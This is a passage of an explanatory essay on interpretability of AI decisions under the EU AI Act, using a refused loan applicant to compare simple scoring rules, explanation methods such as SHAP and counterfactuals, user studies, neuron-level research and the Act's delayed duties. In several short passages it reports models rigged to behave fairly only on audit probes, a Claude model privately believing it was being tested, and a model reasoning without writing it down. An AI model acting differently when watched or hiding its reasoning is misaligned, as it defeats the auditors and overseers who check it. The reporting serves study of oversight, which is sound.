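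She also relies on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data equally well. The more good models there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. But a fact that matters greatly in one good model may not matter in another. The bank might refuse the applicant mainly for her debts if it used its forest, but mainly for her missed payment if it used an equally accurate points table, and the loan data could not show which reason was better.

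None of this guarantees that a particular bank can find a good simple model, and small differences in accuracy matter to lenders. If the table's error rate were one percentage point higher than the forest's, the bank would make 4,000 more mistakes on 400,000 loans. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and human understanding in two areas of public policy and found no direct trade-off between them.

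Part of the cost of a simple model is labour. When Rudin worked on New York's power grid, with cable records going back to the 1880s, she first tried a black box, and its suggestions for repairs made no sense. She then showed simple models to the engineers, who could point out errors in the models and the data. According to Scallan's interview, the final accuracy was well above anything the black boxes had reached. The simple models did better because experts spent time correcting them, and a bank would have to pay for that time. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) also noted that simple models need carefully prepared inputs. It called for tests on real policy problems to compare this effort with the gain in performance and check how well the models predict later cases.

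The Commission's 2020 consultation did not ask how much accuracy people would give up for an interpretable model. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) tested this by offering participants a choice between a black box and a readable rule that was between 25% less accurate and 5% more accurate. Younger participants chose the rule more often than older ones. The paper concluded that the people who use a model should decide which kind they get, but a bank might choose differently from an applicant it refuses. Most participants were computer science and business students, who had no loan at stake.

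### Images and language

Rudin's argument depends on inputs that already mean something, such as a debt ratio. A phone photograph consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything on its own. A points table for photographs could only award points for the brightness of particular pixels, so moving the camera slightly would change all the scores.

Engineers can define more useful features by hand, such as edges and textures, and for years they did. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) showed how much less accurate this approach was than a neural network. In that year's ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. A person could hardly have followed the runner-up step by step either,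 so the gap between the network and a truly simple model was probably larger.

Rudin disputes that image analysis requires black boxes, and her lab is working on interpretable models for cancer detection. Such models can typically show a doctor which part of a scan influenced the result and which earlier cases it resembles. This is useful, but the models are still neural networks, with far more calculations than a person could retrace.

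Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. A points table can use a missed payment, but a person or another program has to find it in a bank statement first. Nobody has built a model that writes, translates or summarises like a large language model and that a person could step through by hand.

### Two explanations of one refusal

If a bank keeps its opaque model, it needs a method for explaining the results afterwards. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used, are feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

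They can give different answers even for a model that anyone can read. For example, if every applicant got the full 50 points on job, income and time as a customer, the original points table would rule out only people with both high debts and a recent missed payment, like the woman who applied for €10,000.

LIME makes altered copies of her application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. A basic version would switch each of her two problems on and off equally often. The model refuses her only when both problems are present. The two problems play identical roles in these tests, so LIME gives them equal weight.

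SHAP compares her with a reference group. Suppose 40% of past applicants had high debts, 10% had a missed payment, and the two were unrelated. The table would then refuse the 4% who had both. SHAP starts from this 4% and replaces the group's facts with hers one at a time, recording how far the refusal rate rises at each step. The size of each rise depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

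| Order in which SHAP adds her facts | Rise due to high debts | Rise due to missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 6 points (4% to 10%) | 90 points (10% to 100%) |
| Missed payment first | 60 points (40% to 100%) | 36 points (4% to 40%) |
| Average | 33 points | 63 points |

The applicant asked only why the bank refused her. According to SHAP, the missed payment counted almost twice as much as the debts. A counterfactual method, which looks for changes that would reverse the result, would report that fixing either problem is enough. Both answers are correct because each method answers a slightly different question.

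The bank can also choose the reference group. If it compares her with applicants of whom 10% had high debts and 40% had missed a payment, the averages swap, and her debts get 63 points. A letter based on this group would draw her attention to her debts, even if the missed payment was the bank's own clerical error.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* examines this freedom. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a company and doctors improving a tool for detecting skin cancer, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining and the person asking want different things. For example, a refused loan applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, which the bank would rather not provide.

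Researchers applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a model that predicted income from 12 facts. SHAP assigned a large share of the responsibility for the result to the first fact, whereas DiCE, a counterfactual method, assigned the largest share to the ninth. The methods can't be checked against a true answer, because there is no unique way to divide responsibility among the inputs of a complicated function. Tests can rule out a method that ignores the model, but they can't show which of two reasonable methods is right.

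Counterfactual explanations give the bank just as much choice over what to say. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts per person, Bordt and colleagues found, for each individual, more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the result. The bank can therefore truthfully tell the applicant that €140 less in repayments would have got her the loan, even though it chose that explanation from many others. For some models, there may be no single change to report. On a breast cancer dataset, changing one measurement was often enough to reverse a linear model's prediction but never reversed a random forest's, although the two models made similarly few errors. A bank that changed the 80 facts one at a time might therefore find no counterfactual and have to search through combinations.

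SHAP's explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction for the same patient could be quite different for the two models. In another test, SHAP's explanations of a classifier that was right 96% of the time were hard to tell apart from those of one trained on random labels, so a plausible explanation does not show that a model has learned anything.

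Many explanation methods test a model on artificial cases unlike any real applicant. A dishonest provider can exploit this by programming the model to treat those cases fairly and real applicants unfairly. An inspector might detect this by reading the code, but Bordt and colleagues worry more about ordinary choices of method, settings and data, each of which the bank can defend as reasonable.

They conclude that an inspector with access to the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, such as by comparing error rates for men and women on data the inspector chooses. This is good advice for an authority, but an applicant has no such access. For her, the practical lesson is that someone other than the bank should choose the explanation method. In their view, if the bank cannot be trusted with that much discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box and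 use an interpretable or otherwise constrained model.

The points table removes some of that discretion. SHAP and LIME weigh the factors behind its result differently, but the applicant needs neither because she can read the rule. The bank still chooses which of many equally accurate tables to adopt. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

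### Scoring the methods against the Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul asked which explanation methods come closest to meeting the Act's requirements. They chose ten methods that each appeared in at least a third of 30 recent surveys and rated them from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation leaves out facts that mattered and whether it stays the same when the input barely changes. They then weighted each property by how strongly they thought a given article of the Act required it.

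| Part of the Act | Highest score (out of 1) | Next two |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV (technical file) | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73; partial dependence plots, 0.70 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (instructions and oversight) | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70; partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 86 (explanation to the person affected) | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68; RuleSHAP, 0.67 |

RuleSHAP and Anchors both produce if-then rules, and a partial dependence plot is a curve showing the average effect of one input. LIME received the lowest possible rating for both stability and resistance to manipulation. It would score 0.40 for Article 86 by the same formula.

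These scores are informed opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT supplied the initial ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. Varying the legal weights by up to 20% did not change the ranking, but that test does not cover errors in the ratings. The researchers also warn that a high score does not prove compliance, and nobody knows whether Article 86 requires a score of 0.8, a score of 0.5, or something the formula leaves out.

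The ranking also depends on a view of manipulation that Bordt and colleagues would dispute. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation and treated this resistance as only a partial requirement of Article 86. If that rating fell to 1, their formula would still rank SHAP first for the article, with a score of 0.73. The ranking may therefore help an honest bank decide where to start, but an authority that suspects a bank of choosing convenient explanations can learn little from it.

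### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An accurate explanation is useful only if it changes what people do. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* argued in 2020 that experiments should compare people who get explanations with people who do not, and should measure the resulting decisions. Asking participants whether they liked an explanation is easier but less reliable, because people can like an explanation that misleads them.

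Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Each participant's model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weight the model gave to each fact, while others saw only the predicted price.

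Participants who could see the weights of the two-fact model were better at working out what it would predict, so the model was interpretable in the ordinary sense. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than participants who could not see the weights. They were also less likely to correct the model when it made a large mistake, as it did for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them from the apartment itself.

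This finding gives reason to doubt that a ban on opaque systems would improve oversight. A loan officer who handles sixty points tables a day may check that each one adds up without asking whether the facts in it are true. The applicant has only one table to read and knows whether she missed a payment. Interpretable models may therefore help the people affected more than the staff responsible for supervising the system.

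Bell and colleagues found that people understood black-box models as well as supposedly interpretable ones. They tested understanding with tasks such as predicting a model's output or naming its most important fact, and suggested that more information about a model may confuse users. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

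*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests when explanations do work. In this later experiment, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. Whether they relied on its wrong answers depended on how hard the answers were to check and how much they stood to gain by checking. Explanations helped when they made checking a hard maze much easier. On this account, a loan officer would get more use from "missed payment fourteen months ago", which she can look up in a minute, than from "unfavourable combination of debt and job history", which gives her nothing to look up even if it describes the forest more accurately.

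The experiments undermine the assumption that a person who can understand a model will notice when it is wrong. Much of the case for both a ban and a duty to explain depends on that assumption. The experiments don't prove that trained loan officers would ignore explanations, because the tasks involved apartments, reviews and mazes rather than loans, and the participants were not professionals with years of practice.

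### What researchers can read inside large neural networks

When the Commission wrote its proposal, hardly anyone could say what most parts of a large language model did. A neuron in such a model is a small unit that combines many numbers into one and passes it on. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to store unrelated concepts. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that year classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

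Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread this evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many jobs that seemed unrelated turned out to have developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

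Cammarata also retrained an early image-recognition network, InceptionV1, with newer design features. The original's last layer was almost unreadable, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in the retrained versions. The changes were meant to help the network learn, which suggests that readability and performance do not always conflict in neural networks either. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

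More systematic tests in November supported part of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team acknowledges that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

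In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research programme, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron added the name John for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, but that most of these neurons are recognisably related to it.

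Critics replied that a model with readable neurons can still be far from readable as a whole. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's figure of under 0.01% can both be fair estimates, since Cammarata was counting neurons with a recognisable function and Hilton was judging how much of the whole computation anyone can explain.

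The number of neurons these models use supports the critics. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) than the smallest did, 21.5% against 37.9%, but about twenty times as many neurons in total. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested needed about 320 specialised neurons per layer for each token. A model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 of them for one token and, counting each token separately, more than 25 million for a bank statement of 2,000 tokens. By comparison, the applicant would have had to answer 18,000 questions to retrace her refusal by the forest.

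The connections between neurons are a further obstacle. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a single-layer model in which some strong connections seem to have a purpose but are irrelevant or even harmful to what the model does. Someone who understood every part of a model could therefore still misread how the parts work together.

Translating a model's activity into words avoids some of these difficulties. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal numbers in a short text, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from the text. If the reconstruction is good, the text must have carried information about the original numbers. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method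 to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Other methods supported the finding.

The same tool can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from context. This would be relevant to an authority investigating a lending system that is not supposed to have information about an applicant's sex. But the presence of the information does not show that the model used it to refuse the applicant, and the tool's training rewards good reconstruction, not truthful explanation. The authority would still need to change the relevant details and see whether the result changed.

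A bank might instead ask a language model to give its own reasons. These may be incomplete, because a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. As models improve in this way, their written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to how they reached an answer.

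According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text already support monitoring at the company, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

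Incomplete interpretability tools can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, which someone who looked only at the model's answers could easily have missed. The investigators in all these cases had full access to the model and wanted to find the truth, whereas an applicant refused by a bank has no access and the bank has less reason to investigate.

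### Which systems a ban would have excluded

A ban on opaque AI in high-risk uses would have had very different effects depending on the kind of data a system works with.

| System | Could a provider replace it with a model people can follow? | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or rearrest score based on a file of facts | Usually, with little or no loss of accuracy but more work on the data | The bank switches to something like the points table |
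| Software that reads scans or photographs | Only in part, because the readable versions are still neural networks | Hospitals lose accurate tools unless the law accepts partial readability |
| Large language model | No | Nobody may use any current model for the task |

In 2020, a bank could have complied with a ban on opaque AI in credit scoring, and most applicants would probably have benefited, because they could have read the scoring rule and found mistakes in their own files. There is much weaker evidence that loan officers would have caught more of the bank's errors.

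The same ban would exclude every current large language model, because no person can trace how one gets from input to output, even with full access to the model. A bank could still use a language model to extract facts from a bank statement if a person checked those facts and the points table, not the model, made the decision.

Cammarata's findings do not change this unless lawmakers also redefine "understand". If they allowed language models by requiring only that most of a system's parts have a function people can recognise, they would also allow the bank's forest, since anyone can read each of its 3,000 trees. The applicant would still be no closer to learning why she was refused.

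## What has happened since the law was adopted

In December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the documentation, logging, transparency and oversight duties for high-risk systems still do not apply to the bank or its provider. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

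### When the duties begin

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

| High-risk system | When the duties begin |
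|---|---|
| New systems for uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems that were already on the market | Only if their design changes significantly |

The original dates for the first two rows were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The last row could matter more to the applicant than the sixteen-month delay. The Act always had a grace period for older systems, and the amendment clarifies that this period covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the provider sells its forest to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same forest to other banks for years without the Act's technical file, logs or instructions.

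Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, and it is unclear under the amendment whether growing 3,000 new trees from newer loans is a significant change of design. If it isn't, the forest could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Replacing the forest with a learned points table, which is more readable, would almost certainly change the design, so the provider would take on the full set of duties that it could avoid by keeping the opaque model.

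The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not in any of the three sections of the Act's third chapter that the amendment postpones. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment does postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The grace period also limits the whole regulation, including Article 86. The applicant would therefore probably fail if she relied on Article 86 against her bank today, and would do better with the data-protection right that the CJEU confirmed in 2025.

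### The reasons for the delay

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess systems, and they thought starting on time would raise companies' costs too much. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The lobbyists got most of what they wanted, although the missed deadlines would have given legislators a reason to delay anyway.

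The legislators postponed all these duties together, although the argument that standards were missing is much stronger for some than for others. A provider can reasonably say that it doesn't know how transparent "sufficiently transparent" is. But it doesn't need a standard to record which 400,000 loans it used for training, or to save the forest's votes.

Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They have a strong argument, because each extra month of the grace period lets providers put more systems on the market under the old conditions. The legislators wrote that they did not mean to reduce the level of protection, but the reduction may be permanent for someone refused on the basis of a model first sold in 2027.

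### What else the amendment changed

Legislators also extended the list of banned practices to AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's overview of the Act now lists nine banned practices, and using an opaque system is not one of them. The overview also says the law is needed partly because it is difficult to find out why an AI system made a decision.

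Under part of the new ban, a provider may sell a system that can foreseeably produce such images only if it has "reasonable and adequate" technical safeguards, which a recital ties to the state of the art. Parliament's 2023 rule on interpretable output also relied on the state of the art. Legislators dropped that wording from Article 13 but have now accepted similar wording for a different danger.

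Several smaller changes affect who writes documentation and who can read it:

- The simplified technical file, previously for small and medium-sized companies, is now also open to somewhat larger ones.
- A company that supplies an AI model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but not if the component is a general-purpose model.
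- A body that protects fundamental rights can get a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider if necessary.
- By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply to certain products.

The second change would help a provider that built its lending system on an open-source language model, since the provider might get no documentation from the model's developer under Article 53. The third could help the applicant indirectly, if an equality body investigated whether the forest disadvantages women. The last could weaken Article 13 for some medical devices, depending on what the Commission accepts as equivalent.

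### What authorities can enforce now

On 2 August 2026, the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the parts of the Act that already apply, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). These include the rules for general-purpose models and a duty to mark AI-generated content, which older generators had until 2 December to meet.

The Commission's AI Office also gained a power that comes closer to requiring interpretability. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the office can generally order it to provide access to the system and "explanations relating to" it, and can fine the company if it disobeys. The company owes these explanations to the office, not to the people affected. The amendment does not specify what happens if the company's own engineers do not understand the system well enough to explain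 it.

Uuk reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions may lead officials to examine the developers' technical documentation, but the public may not learn how good that documentation is, because developers only have to publish a summary of their training content.

### Who decides what "interpret" means

Harmonised standards may do more than Article 13's own wording to determine what providers must do, because authorities presume that a provider complies if it follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Article 13 could be read to require only an error rate and a note on how to read the vote count, or to require a tested explanation of every output. The provider of the random forest could write the error rate and the note in an afternoon, but if the transparency standard required tested explanations, it would have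 to add an explanation method and show that it works.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for high-risk systems. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (European Parliament's research service, 2026). Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing three drafts that directly concern opaque systems, all in the series *AI trustworthiness framework*.

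| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with its reference in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Still in development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Public comment period in Germany ended on 7 October 2026 |

The only finished standard covers how a provider organises its work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October. A provider could follow good procedures throughout and still sell a model nobody understands. The standard fits the earlier suspicion that standards bodies find it easier to specify procedures than to specify understanding, but one standard is too few to establish a pattern.

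JTC 21 originally planned a single document on logging, transparency and oversight, according to a listing by the Serbian standards institute, ISS. The comment period on that version closed in November 2024, and the committee later split the material into three parts. The logging part is CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its international counterpart was further along by June, having reached the final-draft stage, but Smith stressed in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that neither was finished.

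The transparency part matters most for Article 13. Its public summary, in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. The summary doesn't mention explanations, so it is unclear whether the standard will require them. Because the standard has to cover loans, exams and border control, it will probably leave providers a good deal of discretion.

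According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a separate working group on "foundational and societal aspects" is responsible for the oversight draft. DIN, the German standards institute, sells the draft for €105.20 or more. That is a small expense for a bank, but few people refused a loan would pay it to find out what a loan officer should be able to see.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, took up the secrecy of this process in late November. Her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) asks the Commission to make sure the standards organisations work more openly. The request matters for Article 13 because a technical committee may settle the article's practical meaning in documents that few outsiders read, whereas anyone can now compare the drafts in which Parliament and the Council argued over its wording.

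The standards will cover what a provider must do under Articles 9 to 15 and 17, but not how the bank should explain a refusal under Article 86.

### The Commission's guidelines

Guidelines from the European Commission could fill some of these gaps, but so far it has drafted them only on which systems count as high-risk. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the 2 February deadline. Comments were open until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

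Classification matters to a provider that hopes to avoid the high-risk rules, but it does not help one that accepts them decide whether 1,380 votes out of 3,000 is an output that bank staff can "interpret". The European Commission (2026) has promised separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements. It also notes that none of its guidelines are binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

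### What studies of compliance can measure

No provider has yet had to show an authority a technical file for a high-risk system. Nobody can therefore measure how complete these files are, how often loan officers overrule a model because of the instructions they received, or how many applicants get an explanation they can use. No authority has had to decide whether a vote count is enough. Researchers have had to study how people interpret the rules and prepare for them instead.

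*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, contains the most detailed interpretation of Article 13. Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, concludes that providers can generally satisfy the requirement that deployers be able to interpret a system's output by describing the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. He suggests basing the instructions on model cards. On this view, the provider of the forest can comply with a well-written description of its error rates and weaknesses.

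But Schnurr doesn't think a description is always enough. Analyses of particular fields might show that a use needs an interpretable model or an after-the-fact explanation, and he recommends guidelines or standards for each field to settle this. Credit would be an obvious candidate. Schnurr writes that interpretability regularly reduces accuracy, but Rudin disputes this for the kind of data lenders use.

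Schnurr's proposal on accuracy could help a provider that wants to sell the simpler model. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and Schnurr would set the minimum at the average accuracy of the people who previously did the task, or of an older technical system if that was better. Suppose loan officers working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, the points table in 7% and the forest in 6%. The table meets the minimum, so the provider could not claim that the law required it to choose the forest. It is less clear that the table would pass if forests are already standard among lenders, because Schnurr would then include them in the comparison, though he warns against defining the state of the art too narrowly.

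The CERRE members that gave the project support or input included Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com, Mozilla, and telecoms regulators from Belgium and Greece. According to the paper, they are not responsible for its contents. The paper's reading of Article 13 is convenient for companies that sell opaque systems, but it is also close to what the Commission researchers argued in 2023. An authority or a court could still reject this reading.

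Practitioners seem less sure than Schnurr of what the Act requires. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight experts in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. Several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Others said companies lacked people with the skills to use explanation methods properly. One considered tools such as SHAP too technical for most users, although Sovrano and colleagues later ranked SHAP first for every part of the Act they examined.

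Some of the eight interviewees expected companies to respond to vague rules with superficial explanations, produced only to satisfy the regulation. For example, a loan officer might invent reasons for a decision after a random forest has produced it. The interviewees wanted sector-specific rules, clearer standards, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under an authority's supervision. The amended Act gives member states until August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running.

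These interviews are weak evidence of how companies will behave, mainly because the experts were predicting the effects of duties that did not yet apply. The researchers approached 50 people, and the eight who agreed may have had stronger views than the rest. Seven worked in the private sector, several of them in consulting or for AI companies, and none of the eight represented people refused by a system. The paper also attributes one remark about sandboxes to different participants in its text and its table, so counting how many held each opinion would be unwise.

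Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, examined how the Act applies to a system that a company is developing. The system is meant to help hospital staff decide which patients can move to another ward when an intensive-care unit is full. A neural network trained on patient data from 2017 to 2024 predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay and their risks of death and readmission, but it does not recommend whom to move.

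The team held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed several of them, and followed one on a round of the unit. They expected to retrain the network and perhaps change its structure, so they chose methods that explain predictions after the fact and do not depend on the network's internal design. One example is a SHAP heatmap of the five measurements that most affected a prediction over 14 hours. Values that lengthened the predicted stay are marked in red, and those that shortened it are in green. A coordinator who sees that an unusual heart rate drove the prediction can check the monitor.

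Even a team with legal expertise was unsure whether the system was a medical device. They concluded that it was high-risk anyway, because the Act lists systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services. They also concluded that the provider could assess it without an outside body. The basis for the high-risk classification would matter to patients, because Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

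The heatmap is for the coordinator, and the case study includes no explanation for a patient the hospital moves. Two of the study's five authors work for the company building the system, although a university professor served as an outside check on the analysis. The authors argue that their explanations can help meet the Act's requirements on risk, transparency and oversight, but they did not test whether coordinators who see the heatmap catch more wrong predictions than those who see only the number. The experiments with apartment prices and product reviews give reason to doubt that they would. A hospital could run that comparison before the duties begin.

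## How to write an interpretability rule while the methods are immature

The European standard on transparency is still in development, and the Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Their drafters, like Parliament in 2017 and 2023, have to say how well people must understand a system even though there is no agreed test of understanding. For some systems, no existing method would pass a strict test. A ban on opaque systems would be the simplest answer.

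### The argument for a ban

The case for banning opaque AI in high-stakes decisions rests on four claims:

- People must be able to challenge a high-stakes decision about them.
- An opaque system prevents them from doing so.
- Adequate alternatives to opaque systems exist.
- The law can tell an opaque system from an interpretable one.

Few people deny that a refused loan applicant should be able to object, but critics ask why a machine should face a stricter test than the loan officer it replaces. An officer may refuse someone because of their accent while sincerely believing the reason was their debt ratio, and nobody can inspect her brain to find out. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a good reply from Jongepier and Keymolen. If people have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, they keep that right when a bank automates the decision.

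This reply supports something weaker than a ban, though. The officer does her duty by giving reasons that the applicant can dispute, so the same duty applied to the forest of 3,000 trees would require only reasons of that kind. The forest is easier to examine than she is in one respect, because an inspector can submit the same application a thousand times with small changes. But a flaw in the forest affects everyone the bank scores, whereas a prejudiced officer harms only the applicants she handles. That is a good reason to test the forest more thoroughly than anyone tests an officer, but it does not show that people must be able to follow every tree.

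Whether an opaque system prevents an applicant from challenging a refusal depends on what she needs to know. She can prove that the missed payment was a clerical error without reading the model's decision trees, and rerunning the model with altered figures can show her what would have reversed the refusal. Rudin thinks explanations of this kind are generally not enough. The smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person to make. Paying off a debt, for example, is easier for someone with savings.

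Opacity also makes it harder to tell whether a model has accounted for facts outside the file. American judges are supposed to consider the COMPAS score together with the seriousness of the current charge, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know that the score leaves the seriousness of the charge out. Suppose the loan applicant has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. With the points table, she and the officer can see that future income isn't counted. With the forest, neither can easily tell whether some combination of the 80 facts already serves as a proxy for future income. Opacity therefore makes a decision harder to challenge, though seldom impossible, and leaves her dependent on whoever runs the tests.

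The claim about alternatives is strong for tabular data, where simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones, and weak for photographs and language. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), only measuring outcomes can settle whether an interpretable but less accurate system leads to worse outcomes than an opaque but more accurate one. The paper also describes a benefit of interpretable models that accuracy figures don't capture. When a provider updates a model, an officer who has learned where the old model tends to go wrong may not notice that the new one goes wrong elsewhere. With a points table, she could see what had changed.

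Test results can also make an opaque model look better than it is. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than a medical finding. A model like this can do well on data from one hospital and much worse on data from another with different machines.

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes use that needed a fully black-box model. But she also wanted a broad definition of interpretability, adapted to each field. This weakens the claim that the law can tell interpretable systems from black boxes, because a definition broad enough to include a neural network that highlights part of a scan is hard for an inspector to apply. *Transparent AI* (2025) finds that most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use, possibly because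 AI has so many uses.

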